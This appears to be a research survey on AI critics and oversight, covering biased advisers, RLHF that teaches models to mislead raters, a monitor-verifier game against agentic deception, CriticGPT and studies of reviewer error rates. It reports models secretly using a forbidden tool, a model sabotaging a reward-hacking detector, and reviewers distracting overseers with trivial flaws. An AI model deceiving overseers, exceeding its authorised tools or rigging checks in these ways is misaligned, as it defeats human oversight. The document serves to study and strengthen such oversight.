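In a 1985 model of political advice, Calvert showed that a rational decision maker can sometimes benefit from seeking biased advice. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies the idea to foreign policy. If an adviser who normally favours a policy warns against it, the surprise alerts the leader to a danger in a way a neutral adviser's warning could not.

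The reviewers from the first section show how this can happen. Suppose 10% of code changes are flawed, and an overseer rejects a change only if it is more likely than not to be flawed. A flag from the balanced reviewer raises the chance of a flaw to 31%, so the overseer still accepts the change, as they would have without the review. A flag from the lenient reviewer raises it to 69%, so the overseer rejects the change. The lenient reviewer misses more flaws, but it is the only one of the three whose criticism can change this overseer's decision.

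Endorsements can benefit in the same way. If an overseer will release software only when the chance of a flaw is below 1%, approval from the balanced reviewer is not enough, because it leaves a 2.7% chance, but approval from the harsh reviewer is enough, because it leaves only 0.4%. An overseer inclined to accept should therefore look for criticism from a friendly reviewer, and one inclined to reject should look for praise from a hostile one.

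The overseer has to know which outcome the reviewer favors, though. A reviewer that knows how the overseer reasons could criticize something unimportant to look independent, then praise the part it cares about.

### Opposed advocates

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, ask why a decision maker might hear from two advocates instead of hiring one neutral investigator. They assume that pay can depend only on the final decision. If a neutral investigator finds strong evidence on both sides, it may cancel out, leaving the decision and the pay the same as if the investigator had found nothing. The investigator therefore has little reason to search both sides thoroughly. If two advocates each earn a bonus when their own side wins, both have a reason to search.

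*Partisan Advocates*, a later paper, relaxes the assumption about pay by allowing contracts that base advisers' pay on the information they provide as well as on the decision. It finds that partisan advisers cost less to hire than impartial ones, especially when they act as advocates.

A critic model rewarded for each proven flaw is an advocate against the work. The overseer should expect it to leave out the work's strengths, so its failure to praise the work is not evidence against it. But if the critic has searched hard and reports no flaws, that is better evidence that the work is sound than the same report from a neutral reviewer that had no reason to search hard. The author's own model is an advocate for the work, so the overseer should give its endorsements only as much weight as the evidence that comes with them.

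### What a reviewer might be after

An AI reviewer might want flawed work accepted, perhaps because it is a copy of the model that wrote the work, or because training rewarded it whenever a change went through. Its best options are to praise the work falsely or to keep quiet about the flaws. It has no reason to invent a serious flaw, so an overseer who knows its aim can believe its serious criticisms even without evidence the overseer can check. The overseer should give its praise no weight. The rule of trusting criticisms over endorsements fits this kind of reviewer best.

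Even when the overseer can verify a criticism, they have to be careful about acting on it. For example, a reviewer might complain that a program checks a user's permissions twice and suggest deleting the second check. The overseer can easily confirm that there are two checks, but if the second covers a case the first misses, deleting it creates a security hole. The claim that the program is safe without the second check is an endorsement, even though it is part of a criticism, and it deserves no more trust than any other endorsement.

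A reviewer that wants good work blocked will invent flaws, and so will one that is rewarded for every flaw it reports, even if it doesn't care what happens to the work. Criticism from either is worthless without supporting evidence, because they would criticize any work. Their approval would be strong evidence that the work is good, because they gain nothing by approving. An overseer should therefore trust their approval more than their unsupported criticism.

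Checking witnesses restores the advantage of criticisms, because an input that supposedly crashes the program can be run. The overseer doesn't have to check every one. Suppose the reviewer earns one point for each flaw it reports but loses F points if the overseer checks the flaw and finds it invented. If the overseer checks a random share p of the reports, an invented flaw earns on average

(1 − p) − pF

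This is negative when p is greater than 1/(1 + F). With a fine of one point, the overseer has to check more than half of the reports. With a fine of nine points, checking more than 10% is enough. The calculation assumes that invented flaws always fail the check and that the reviewer can't predict which reports the overseer will choose. But heavy fines also discourage an honest reviewer from mentioning flaws that it suspects but can't demonstrate, including the hidden errors in obfuscated arguments.

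### True criticisms that distract

Checking the evidence for each criticism does not protect an overseer from an AI reviewer that reports only true but trivial flaws. Suppose the reviewer detects that a program lets strangers read customer data, but submits only 40 comments about inconsistent variable names. Each comment is correct and takes three minutes to check. After two hours, the overseer has confirmed all 40 and the reviewer has perfect precision, even though it never reported the exposed data.

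In a second model in Milgrom's paper, the buyer can take in only a few facts about the product, so the salesman presents the most favourable ones. The buyer then assumes that every other fact is no better than the worst one presented. Similarly, a reviewer that wants work accepted but has to report some flaws would choose the mildest. An overseer who suspects this should assume that any flaws the reviewer left out are at least as serious as the ones it reported.

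The distracting reviewer makes true criticisms but leaves a flaw unreported. The 40 comments show that the variable names are inconsistent, but they are no evidence about the rest of the program. The overseer may still think that a reviewer careful enough to notice variable names would have noticed a data leak.

Asking for the most serious flaw first makes this harder. A reviewer that responds by complaining about a variable name implies that it found nothing worse, which is an endorsement the overseer can hold against it if someone later finds the leak. Rewarding reviewers for the severity of the flaws they report, rather than the number, also helps, but someone then has to judge severity, and a reviewer can exaggerate it.

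### How training creates these aims

Developers can give a model these aims without meaning to. They often train models by rewarding outputs that people rate highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If raters can't tell whether an output is correct, the method rewards the model for seeming correct.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by giving people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers. RLHF made the model better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. People accepted more of its incorrect answers, by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems. These errors, which the paper calls false positives, are flaws that an overseer would miss.

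A reviewer trained on overseers' ratings may learn to tell them what they already believe, since they will rate that highly. If its reward depends on how many of its comments developers act on, it may learn to suggest small, easy changes. If it shares a reward with the author for finished work, it may learn to approve the author's work.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, trace the problem to evaluators who see only part of what an AI agent did. They use an inequality from earlier work by Lang and colleagues (2024). If a strategy looks best to the evaluator but isn't, then

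extra overrating of that strategy ≥ true value of the best strategy − true value of that strategy

For example, if an honest strategy is worth 80 points and a dishonest one is worth 60, the dishonest one scores higher only if the evaluator overrates it by more than 20 points relative to the honest one. Training on the evaluator's scores then favours whatever caused the overrating.

Li and colleagues demonstrated this with three small open models that answered questions by searching the web. The models also had a tool that returned the correct answer, but were told they were not authorised to use it. Training that rewarded only correct answers raised their use of the tool from less than 1% of questions to more than 99%. On 5% to 15% of questions, the trained models also hid their use of the tool by presenting its answer as the result of an ordinary search.

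The effect was less consistent in a role-playing test in which each agent had a private log of its own past misconduct, such as planting backdoors in a customer's code, and the customer asked what had gone wrong. Deception fell after training in two of the three models, and the results ranged from 31% to 93%. These results contradict Li and colleagues' statement that training drove deception to nearly 100% in every task.

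An AI can also deceive overseers through a reviewing tool it builds. Li and colleagues cite a case from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which developers asked a model to build a detector for reward hacking, meaning tricks that earn reward without doing the task properly. The model built a credible-looking detector but deliberately designed it to miss subtle tricks. An overseer who relied on it would have been falsely reassured each time it missed one.

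### A game of agent, monitor and verifier

To remove the incentive to deceive, Li and colleagues set up a game. An agent does a task, and an evaluator who sees only part of the record gives it a reward R. A monitor, which is a second AI, then reads the whole record and either accuses the agent of deception or gives an all-clear. Finally, a verifier checks the monitor's report and gives it a score v. The payoffs are

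monitor's payoff = v

agent's payoff = R − λv

where λ sets the size of the penalty. In the theory, the monitor scores +c for correctly exposing deception, 0 for a correct all-clear and −c for anything else, including an invented accusation or an all-clear for a deceptive agent.

With a perfect verifier, the monitor does best by telling the truth. If the agent was deceptive, the monitor gains c for exposing it and loses c for missing it. If the agent was honest, the monitor gains nothing for clearing it and loses c for accusing it.

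Li and colleagues prove that the monitor stays honest despite some verifier error, if the verifier's average score for every report is less than c/2 away from the correct score. Suppose c is 1 and the agent was honest, so a correct all-clear should score 0 and an invented accusation −1. If the verifier can be off by up to 0.4, the all-clear scores at least −0.4 and the invented accusation at most −0.6, so the monitor still prefers to tell the truth. If it can be off by up to 0.6, the all-clear might score −0.6 and the invented accusation −0.4, and the monitor would then score higher by lying.

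The scoring rule protects better against missed deception than against false alarms. When the agent was deceptive, the correct scores for exposing the deception and missing it differ by 2c, so the verifier's error would have to reach c before the monitor gained by keeping quiet. The monitor can start to gain from inventing accusations when the error reaches c/2.

The agent also needs a reason to be honest. The proof assumes that at least one of the truly best strategies is honest, and that the expected penalty for deception is greater than the extra reward from fooling the evaluator. If deception adds 0.3 to the reward and a perfect verifier always gives proven deception a score of 1, the penalty weight λ must be greater than 0.3. If the verifier's scores can be off by 0.4, it might score proven deception at only 0.6 and a correct all-clear for an honest agent at 0.4 instead of 0, so the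 honest agent would be penalized too. The two scores would then differ by only 0.2, and λ would have to be greater than 1.5 to be sure of deterring deception.

Li and colleagues' system required the monitor to support every accusation by quoting what the agent did, quoting the evidence against it and explaining the connection in one sentence. A simple program checked that the quotations appeared in the record. If they did, a language model rated from 0 to 4 how well they supported the accusation.

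Praise scores at most 2 on this scale, even when it is true and well supported. A 2 earns zero reward, so the monitor gains nothing by flattering the agent. The same cap applies to complaints about formatting, citation style, weak reasoning or wrong answers, which removes the reward for most trivial criticisms. The monitor can still give an all-clear, which earns zero if the verifier agrees and −1 if it doesn't. To check an all-clear, the verifier must itself search the record for deception, whereas it can check an accusation from the quoted evidence and a little context.

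In theory, the monitor should lose c for an unsupported accusation. In the actual system, it scores zero when the verifier finds its accusation unsupported or inconclusive, the same as for a correct all-clear. The agent is not penalized for such an accusation, but the scoring does not discourage the monitor from making one.

The method worked well in the experiments. Use of the forbidden answer tool fell from nearly 100% to zero, and the models answered 38% to 47% of questions correctly without it, compared with 16% to 33% before any training. In the role-playing test, deception fell to between 6% and 9%. Results were similar when a weaker model monitored a stronger one. Another AI judge measured the deception rates, and it agreed with people on 93% of a sample of 480 answers.

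Witnesses were not enough unless the monitor also kept learning. When Li and colleagues kept the same format and verifier but stopped the monitor from learning, the agents still used the forbidden tool on 25% to 97% of questions. The verifier could confirm the accusations it received, but the agents had found forms of deception that the monitor did not report.

Removing the check on quotations was even worse. The verifier then approved 51% of the reports it should have rejected, compared with 2% in the full system. The agent used the forbidden tool almost every time, and it had little reason to stop because it faced a penalty whether or not it cheated.

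Li and colleagues report that the full system's verifier error was below the c/2 limit, at 0.18c to 0.49c depending on the model used as verifier. But these figures come from average error rates, and the theorem is about the worst case. If an agent or monitor found one kind of wording that reliably fooled the verifier, the guarantee would fail even though the average might barely change.

The proof also covers only deception that leaves evidence in the record. Use of the forbidden tool was easier to catch because every instance appeared there for the monitor to quote. If an agent misled the evaluator without leaving evidence there, the monitor would have nothing to quote, and an all-clear would count as correct.

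## Experiments in which people judge work with AI critiques

A critic can quote a faulty line or supply a failing input, but this evidence helps only if the overseer checks it and draws the right conclusion. Since 2022, researchers have tested this by giving people AI-written critiques and measuring how their judgements change. Much of the later work builds on experiments by Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI.

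### Helping people find flaws in summaries

The models' main task was to summarise what a passage said about one topic, such as a story's setting. The passages were short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages, mostly news. Contractors wrote summaries, which a model learned to imitate. The contractors then criticised that model's summaries, and a new model learned to write both summaries and critiques. In a third round, contractors judged whether the model's critiques were valid and helpful, so that it could also learn to score critiques. Because a single model learned all these jobs, the critic had the same abilities as the author.

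In the main experiment, Saunders and colleagues asked people to write every criticism they could think of for a summary. Some worked alone. Others saw up to eight critiques from the model, ranked by its estimate of how helpful each was, and could adopt any with a click. People with this help reported about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. Most of their criticisms came from the model, and they edited only 15.3% of the ones they adopted.

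People also judged the model's summaries more harshly when they had help. They criticised 78% of the summaries and rated them 4.9 out of 7 on average, compared with 54% and 5.6 when working alone. Most of the extra criticisms concerned minor flaws, often omissions, though people found more serious flaws too.

A gullible reader who adopted every suggestion would also report more flaws. To test for this, Saunders and colleagues had contractors write misleading summaries, each with a subtle flaw, and record what the flaw was. In one summary, soldiers came to take away a character's mother. The model's critique pointed out that they took her father, which a reader can confirm from the passage. People found the planted flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with critiques, a large improvement, though they still missed more than half of the flaws.

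The contractors who wrote the misleading summaries also judged everyone's other criticisms. They considered 73% of criticisms valid when people worked alone and 71% when people had help. But people with help wrote more criticisms, both valid and invalid. Valid criticisms per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, and invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 if the percentages cover the same criticisms. Every summary in this test was flawed, so no invalid criticism could have made anyone reject a sound summary.

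In a smaller trial, Saunders and colleagues attached supporting quotations to the critiques. On these short passages, the quotations didn't help people find more flaws, but people finished a little under a minute sooner. Highlighting the words that the critique shared with the passage saved almost as much time.

### Flaws that a model detects but does not explain

Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to criticise. Contractors found nothing wrong with over 30% of the best models' summaries, compared with fewer than 15% of the weakest models'. Models could find flaws in their own work, which fits Marro and colleagues' conclusion that catching errors is easier than avoiding them. The improvement with size was less clear on artificial tasks such as addition, and Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think it was fundamental.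 People's critiques were still much more helpful than the best model's.

Saunders and colleagues then tested whether a model that can detect a flawed answer can also explain the flaw. They measured both abilities by using each to choose between two of the model's answers to the same question. To measure detection, they kept the answer that the model rated less likely to contain a flaw. To measure critique, they had the model criticise both answers, asked a person how serious each criticism was, and kept the answer with the less serious criticism. If choosing by detection yields better answers than choosing by critique, the model detects something its critiques leave out.

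On summaries, detection picked better answers than critique, and the gap showed no sign of shrinking in larger models. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) describes the missing criticisms as problems that models "can't or don't articulate". Detection also did better on 3-SAT, the logic problem described earlier, but critique did better on addition and on a set of reading questions. Critique may have done better on those tasks because its test includes a check on whether each criticism is valid. A model can guess at a flaw and the check will reject bad guesses, whereas a model that gives only a score gets no such help.

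Some of the gap on summaries may have a cause other than unexplained flaws. Saunders and colleagues suggest that a model might recognise the writing style of a contractor who tends to make mistakes, and so predict that the summary is flawed without having found anything wrong with it.

Saunders and colleagues gave their largest model pairs of honest and misleading summaries, had it write several critiques of each summary, and used the critique it scored as most helpful. The model chose better between the summaries as it wrote more critiques, but its performance levelled off below what it achieved by simply estimating whether each summary was flawed.

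A review that reports no flaws is therefore weaker evidence of soundness than the model's ability to detect flaws would suggest. Suppose half of all summaries are flawed, and that of the flawed ones, a model detects 80% but can explain the flaw in only 60%. Suppose also that it never criticises a sound summary. A summary that draws no criticism would then have a 17% chance of being flawed if the model reported everything it detected, and a 29% chance if it reported only what it could explain.

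The model's separate yes-or-no score can recover some of this lost information. In one example from Saunders and colleagues, a summary correctly listed three ways of accompanying Bach's motets. The model was required to criticise it anyway and wrote three complaints, including that the summary should explain what "a cappella" means. A contractor judged all three unhelpful. The model scored the chance of a real flaw at 18%, which was a better guide than the complaints. When the score is high and the critiques are weak, the overseer has a reason to read the work more closely but no specific flaw to check.

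### CriticGPT and planted bugs

The critic models that Saunders and colleagues trained learned only by imitation, so they were unlikely to produce a criticism that no contractor would have written. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) instead trained a critic on people's ratings. Their model, CriticGPT, is based on GPT-4 and reviews Python code written by ChatGPT.

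A contractor rating critiques of unfamiliar code may not know whether a complaint is valid or whether the critic missed something worse. McAleese and colleagues therefore had contractors insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They asked contractors to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractor who inserted a bug then rated several critiques of the altered code, already knowing one serious flaw that a good critique should mention.

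A second model, called a reward model, learned to predict these ratings, and CriticGPT learned to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in automated tests. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because raters disagreed more when they had no known bug to look for.

In one example, a program was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir". It checked whether the file's path started with those characters, and CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name would get past the check. An overseer can confirm this by trying "/safedir2". In the same review, CriticGPT complained that the program opened files only for reading, which was true, but it exaggerated how much this mattered.

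McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with contractors who had a median of five years' Python experience. The contractors could run the code and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. On planted bugs, CriticGPT caught far more than the contractors did, and other contractors preferred its critiques more than 80% of the time. On errors that ChatGPT had made naturally, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 62.8% of the time.

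The result for natural errors is the better guide to ordinary use, because CriticGPT trained mostly on planted bugs and learned to ignore some kinds of error that were rare among them. But that result is also biased, because the test included only natural errors that a contractor had already noticed. It left out the errors that people miss, which are the ones they most need a critic for. Preference is also a weak measure of accuracy, because raters often disagreed about which critique was better overall. They agreed much more about whether a critique mentioned a known bug.

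The gap between detecting a flaw and explaining it was less clear for code than for summaries. McAleese and colleagues trained separate models to detect whether someone had tampered with code. In the 10% of cases where the largest model was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. A critic can therefore sometimes explain a flaw that a model trained only to detect tampering has missed.

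### Catching more real bugs by accepting more invented ones

McAleese and colleagues also asked contractors whether each critique contained a nitpick or an invented bug, which the paper calls a hallucination. An invented bug is a false alarm, while a nitpick may be true but too trivial to matter. People working alone produced the fewest nitpicks and invented bugs, followed by people working with CriticGPT, CriticGPT alone, and ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues show the rates in a bar chart without exact figures, but describe the models' rates as much higher than people's and CriticGPT's rate as still "quite high".

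People who worked with CriticGPT started from its finished critique and could edit it. They often deleted comments and less often added their own. The joint critiques were no more thorough than CriticGPT's but contained fewer false alarms. Contractors preferred the joint critiques to those written by people alone 60.4% of the time, which is no better than the 62.8% for critiques written by CriticGPT alone.

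Critics that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. McAleese and colleagues developed a search method, Force Sampling Beam Search, that lets them choose how much of one to accept in return for the other. The program makes the critic quote a piece of the code and comment on it, whether or not the critic would have chosen to say more. It generates four possible continuations, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and makes the critic add another comment to each. After four rounds, it has 28 candidate critiques, and it picks the one with the highest total:

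total = reward model's score + bonus × number of quoted passages

Suppose one critique has two comments and a score of 1.0, and another has four comments and a score of 0.7. With a bonus of 0.1 per comment, the shorter critique ranks higher, at 1.2 to 1.1. With a bonus of 0.2, the longer one ranks higher, at 1.5 to 1.4. The longer critique is more likely to mention the real bug, but also more likely to contain a false alarm.

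Without this search, CriticGPT made fewer false claims than ChatGPT, but its critiques of natural errors could be less thorough. With the search, it averaged two to five comments, depending on the bonus. People working with CriticGPT achieved a better combination of thoroughness and accuracy than the models alone did at any setting. McAleese and colleagues do not know which setting would produce the best training data, because to find out they would have to repeat all the data collection and training at each one.

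The bonus also changes how much an overseer should trust CriticGPT. With a low bonus, CriticGPT resembles the lenient reviewer in the first section, whose criticisms deserve more weight. With a high bonus, it is closer to the harsh reviewer, so the absence of a serious complaint is stronger evidence that the work is good. An overseer who doesn't know the bonus can't tell how much weight to give a criticism or the absence of one.

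McAleese and colleagues warn that invented bugs could lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that this sometimes happened to the people labelling OpenAI's training data, but does not give a rate.

### Whether critiques lead to better decisions

An overseer usually has to accept or reject the work, and a longer list of flaws does not guarantee a better decision. Before their main experiment, Saunders and colleagues asked people to choose the better of two summaries, and counted a choice as correct if it matched the combined judgement of five people who had no help. People chose more accurately when they had critiques written by other people. Critiques written by the model helped them choose faster, but the gain in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance. Saunders and colleagues dropped this experiment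 because it needed too much data to show an effect.

McAleese and colleagues got a similar result with difficult programming problems. They gave contractors two solutions, only one of which passed all the tests, and 20 minutes to choose between them without running any code. Critiques from CriticGPT's predecessors did not significantly help the contractors choose correctly. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the comparison was uneven, because they had sampled ChatGPT many times to find correct solutions to such hard problems but gave the critic only one attempt at each solution. The experiment therefore does not show that a critic with more computing power would also fail.

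Critiques looked more useful when McAleese and colleagues applied CriticGPT to ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". CriticGPT had trained mainly on code, but most of this data was not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

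If 6% is the base rate of serious flaws and the contractors judged the flagged answers correctly, a flag from CriticGPT multiplied the odds of a serious flaw by about five. The flags would then be useful for choosing which answers to check again, even though 76% of them did not reveal a serious flaw. The true factor may be lower, because contractors working without critiques probably missed some flaws, so the base rate could be above 6%, and some contractors who saw a critique may have accepted a bad one.

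### When people already believe the answer

Overseers often expect an AI to be right before they look at its work, especially if it usually is. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied how this expectation affects overseers' judgement. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. People gave an initial answer, discussed the question with a language model, and answered again. They knew that the model was usually right, and the researchers had chosen the questions so that its own answer was correct on exactly three of the four. Before the discussion, half of the participants also read an argument from the model for each of the two answers.

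People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by accepting all the model's answers. On average, the discussions raised the odds people gave to the model's answer by a factor of about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong.

Reading both arguments made people more cautious. They raised their odds on the model's answer by a factor of about 2.9, compared with 5.0 for people who hadn't read the arguments. They were also more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong, though Recchia and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, which was not a significant improvement. When a model is right 75% of the time, extra caution helps on only a quarter of the questions and may do harm on the rest, though Recchia and colleagues did not detect such harm.

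Some people overcame the model's errors by questioning it. In 72 conversations, people reached the right answer even though the model had first chosen a wrong one. In 20 of these, the model switched to the right answer. In 40 others, people drew out contradictions, pieced together the answer from several responses, or did both. Recchia and colleagues warn that questioning may not work with a model that makes consistent mistakes or is good at deceiving people.

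The second study gave people more time and outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For every question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half the freelancers also received a list of questions from GPT-4 that they could research to test its answer.

The lists of suggested questions did not help. Freelancers who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. Experts judged that only about 40% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert somewhere useful. Ten more people did the research without any AI help and also scored 73%. Two of them did better than all 106 freelancers in the main study.

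Doing research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer when it was wrong, including in a later group that earned a $15 bonus for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people grew more confident whenever they confirmed any part of GPT-4's reasoning. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, so a reader who checks those first may become more convinced of the conclusion. People might avoid this problem by researching a specific criticism, but neither study tested that.

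Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier, more encouraging experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people working with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Recchia and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit may have come from people answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. That approach becomes less useful as models learn more of what people know.

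### Reasons to doubt and reasons to agree

Other experiments suggest that supporting explanations can do harm when an AI is wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports experiments in which people checked factual claims with different kinds of AI help. People who saw the AI's verdict, evidence and reasoning did worse than people without help on claims the AI got wrong. There was no sign of this among people who saw only the evidence, used only a search tool, or read two AI outputs with opposite verdicts. The opposing output may have worked like a criticism, by giving people a reason to question a verdict they might otherwise have accepted.

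*Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which people relied less on an AI's wrong predictions when they saw reasons to doubt the AI than when they saw reasons to agree with it. It proposes showing people reasons to doubt the AI only when their trust in it is high, so that they don't also start rejecting good advice.

People may also be persuaded by a supporting explanation because it sounds thorough. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the AI cited sources or when its explanation was visibly inconsistent, since both gave them something to check.

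These experiments favour giving overseers criticisms as well as endorsements, but people do not necessarily find criticisms more convincing. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) showed 373 people statements about events such as car accidents, along with an AI's verdict on whether each was true or deceptive. The AI was fictitious, and people learned that it was right either 54% or 89% of the time. They followed the more accurate version more closely, but they departed further from more confident verdicts, especially when the verdict was that the writer was lying. Their changes either made the AI's judgements less accurate or had no effect on accuracy.

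This is one of the few experiments in which people saw both accusations and reassurances, some correct and some not. It suggests that people may give an unsupported accusation too little weight. The result may not carry over to AI-written code, though. Loconte and colleagues point out that people usually assume others are honest and that calling someone a liar is socially risky. Neither applies to telling a program's author that a test fails. The AI also gave no reasons, so the experiment can't show how people would respond to an accusation they could check.

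A shared critique can also make reviewers less independent. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people used the same AI critique to rate a research paper and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The sample is far too small to establish an effect, but the narrower range would be expected if the critique had anchored the ratings. An overseer who saw four similar scores might mistake them for four independent opinions.

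### Sound work and deceptive critics

Most of the evidence that critiques help comes from tests on work already known to be flawed. Saunders and colleagues' misleading summaries all contained a planted flaw, and McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT mainly on code with a known bug. A test that contains only flawed work cannot show whether a critic that condemns everything would lead people to reject sound work. The experiments that mixed right and wrong answers can detect this harm, but they mostly tested explanations or opposing arguments rather than criticisms from a trained critic.

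Leaving out sound work could reverse an experiment's conclusion. Suppose people working alone reject 50% of flawed work and 10% of sound work, and critiques raise these figures to 70% and 25%. An experiment that used only flawed work would show a gain of 20 percentage points in correct decisions. If half of the work an overseer sees is flawed, the share of correct decisions rises only from 70% to 72.5%. If a tenth is flawed, it falls from 86% to 74.5%.

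The critics' training or instructions in these experiments also favoured valid criticisms. Recchia and colleagues' first study comes closest to an exception, because one of the two arguments always supported the wrong answer, but people knew that the model had argued for both sides. CriticGPT invented bugs by mistake, and contractors could often spot and delete them. However, McAleese and colleagues noticed that contractors sometimes didn't know particular Python libraries well enough. A critic meant to get sound code rejected could invent bugs involving those libraries.

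## How often AI reviewers miss flaws and raise false alarms

Several studies have given AI models a mix of sound and flawed work with known answers to measure how often they miss flaws and how often they raise false alarms. Some models accept almost everything, while others reject a large share of correct work.

### Models that approve bad criticisms

In *Beyond Consensus*, 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then judged whether each comment was valid. Human experts labelled the comments from six of the models and found 7.5% of them invalid. Most of the invalid comments made incorrect suggestions, and about a fifth referred to code that was not in the student's program.

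Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. For a judge exactly at those limits, a rejection multiplies the odds that a comment is invalid by about six, raising the chance from 7.5% to 34%. An approval lowers the chance only to 6%. These judges resemble the lenient reviewer in the first section.

The judges were reviewing criticisms, so a judge that approved an invalid comment was agreeing with a false alarm or bad advice. At these rates, an overseer who asks a second model to screen a critic's comments would still receive at least three-quarters of the bad ones, all approved by the second model.

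Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strictest judge. It rejected 53.5% of the invalid comments, but also 16.2% of the valid ones. It catches more invalid comments than the other judges, but each of its rejections is weaker evidence. A rejection multiplies the odds that a comment is invalid by only 3.3.

Models can make the same mistake outside programming. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) discusses an argument that claims to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and its second is that all her beliefs are true. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts rated the critique's strength at 0 to 0.1 out of 1, because the premise only describes what someone believes. Claude Opus 4 rated it 0.9. Cooper and colleagues chose this example as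 one of the model's largest errors, so it does not show how common such errors are.

### The minority veto

A majority vote among the 14 judges rejected only 19.2% of the invalid comments. *Beyond Consensus* proposes a minority veto, which rejects a comment if at least four of the 14 judges object. The veto rejected 30.9% of the invalid comments and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. It was also less affected by missing verdicts, which made up 9.7% of the judges' output.

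The gain for an overseer is small. A comment that isn't vetoed has a 5.5% chance of being invalid, compared with 7.5% before judging, and a vetoed comment has a 36% chance. The threshold of four came from comments that people had already labelled, so an overseer with different work or different judges would need new labels to choose a threshold.

The veto would work far better if the judges erred independently. If each wrongly rejected 4% of valid comments at random, four or more would object to the same valid comment only about 0.2% of the time. The veto actually rejected 4.5% of valid comments, so the judges must often have objected to the same ones. *HALLMARK* (2026) found a similar pattern among models that check whether citations are real. Models that were similarly prone to false alarms also tended to make the same errors, so combining them added little independent evidence.

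With some human labels, an overseer can instead correct for the judges' leniency. If g is the share of a model's comments that are valid, then

share approved = g × (approval rate for valid comments) + (1 − g) × (approval rate for invalid comments)

For example, suppose a judge approves 96% of valid comments and 75% of invalid ones, and it approves 93% of a new model's comments. Solving for g, the share of the model's comments that are valid, gives only about 86%. *Beyond Consensus* fits such equations for all the judges and comment-writing models together, and its estimates of g were within 1.2 percentage points of the human figures. These estimates help an overseer choose which model to use as a critic, but they do not identify the bad comments. The method also assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model whose comments it judges.

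### Models that reject correct code

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found the opposite tendency. They took more than 700 short programming tasks from three benchmarks. Each task had a correct program and a buggy one, and they asked five models to judge, without running the code, whether each program met its written requirement. Jin and Chen call a false alarm a "false negative", and they call a false assurance, where the model says a buggy program meets the requirement, a "false positive".

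They used three prompts. The shortest asked only for a yes or no, and the second also asked for an explanation. The longest told the model to explain any "no" answer and then fix the code. The table gives the results of the shortest and longest prompts on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 tasks, with the likelihood ratios they imply.

| Model | Prompt | Buggy programs rejected | Correct programs rejected | A rejection multiplies the odds of a bug by | An approval divides the odds by |
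|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Shortest | 97.6% | 26.2% | 3.7 | 30 |
| GPT-4o | Longest | 100% | 73.2% | 1.4 | No bugs missed |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Shortest | 97.6% | 26.2% | 3.7 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Longest | 99.4% | 36.0% | 2.8 | 105 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Shortest | 91.5% | 25.6% | 3.6 | 8.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Longest | 94.5% | 34.1% | 2.8 | 12 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | Shortest | 93.3% | 35.9% | 2.6 | 9.6 |
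| Mistral Small 3.1 | Longest | 95.1% | 48.8% | 1.9 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Shortest | 82.9% | 57.3% | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Longest | 93.9% | 84.1% | 1.1 | 2.6 |

In every row, an approval is stronger evidence than a rejection. If 10% of programs were buggy, a rejection from GPT-4o under the longest prompt would raise the chance of a bug to only 13%, while an approval from Claude Sonnet 4.5 under the same prompt would lower it to about 0.1%.

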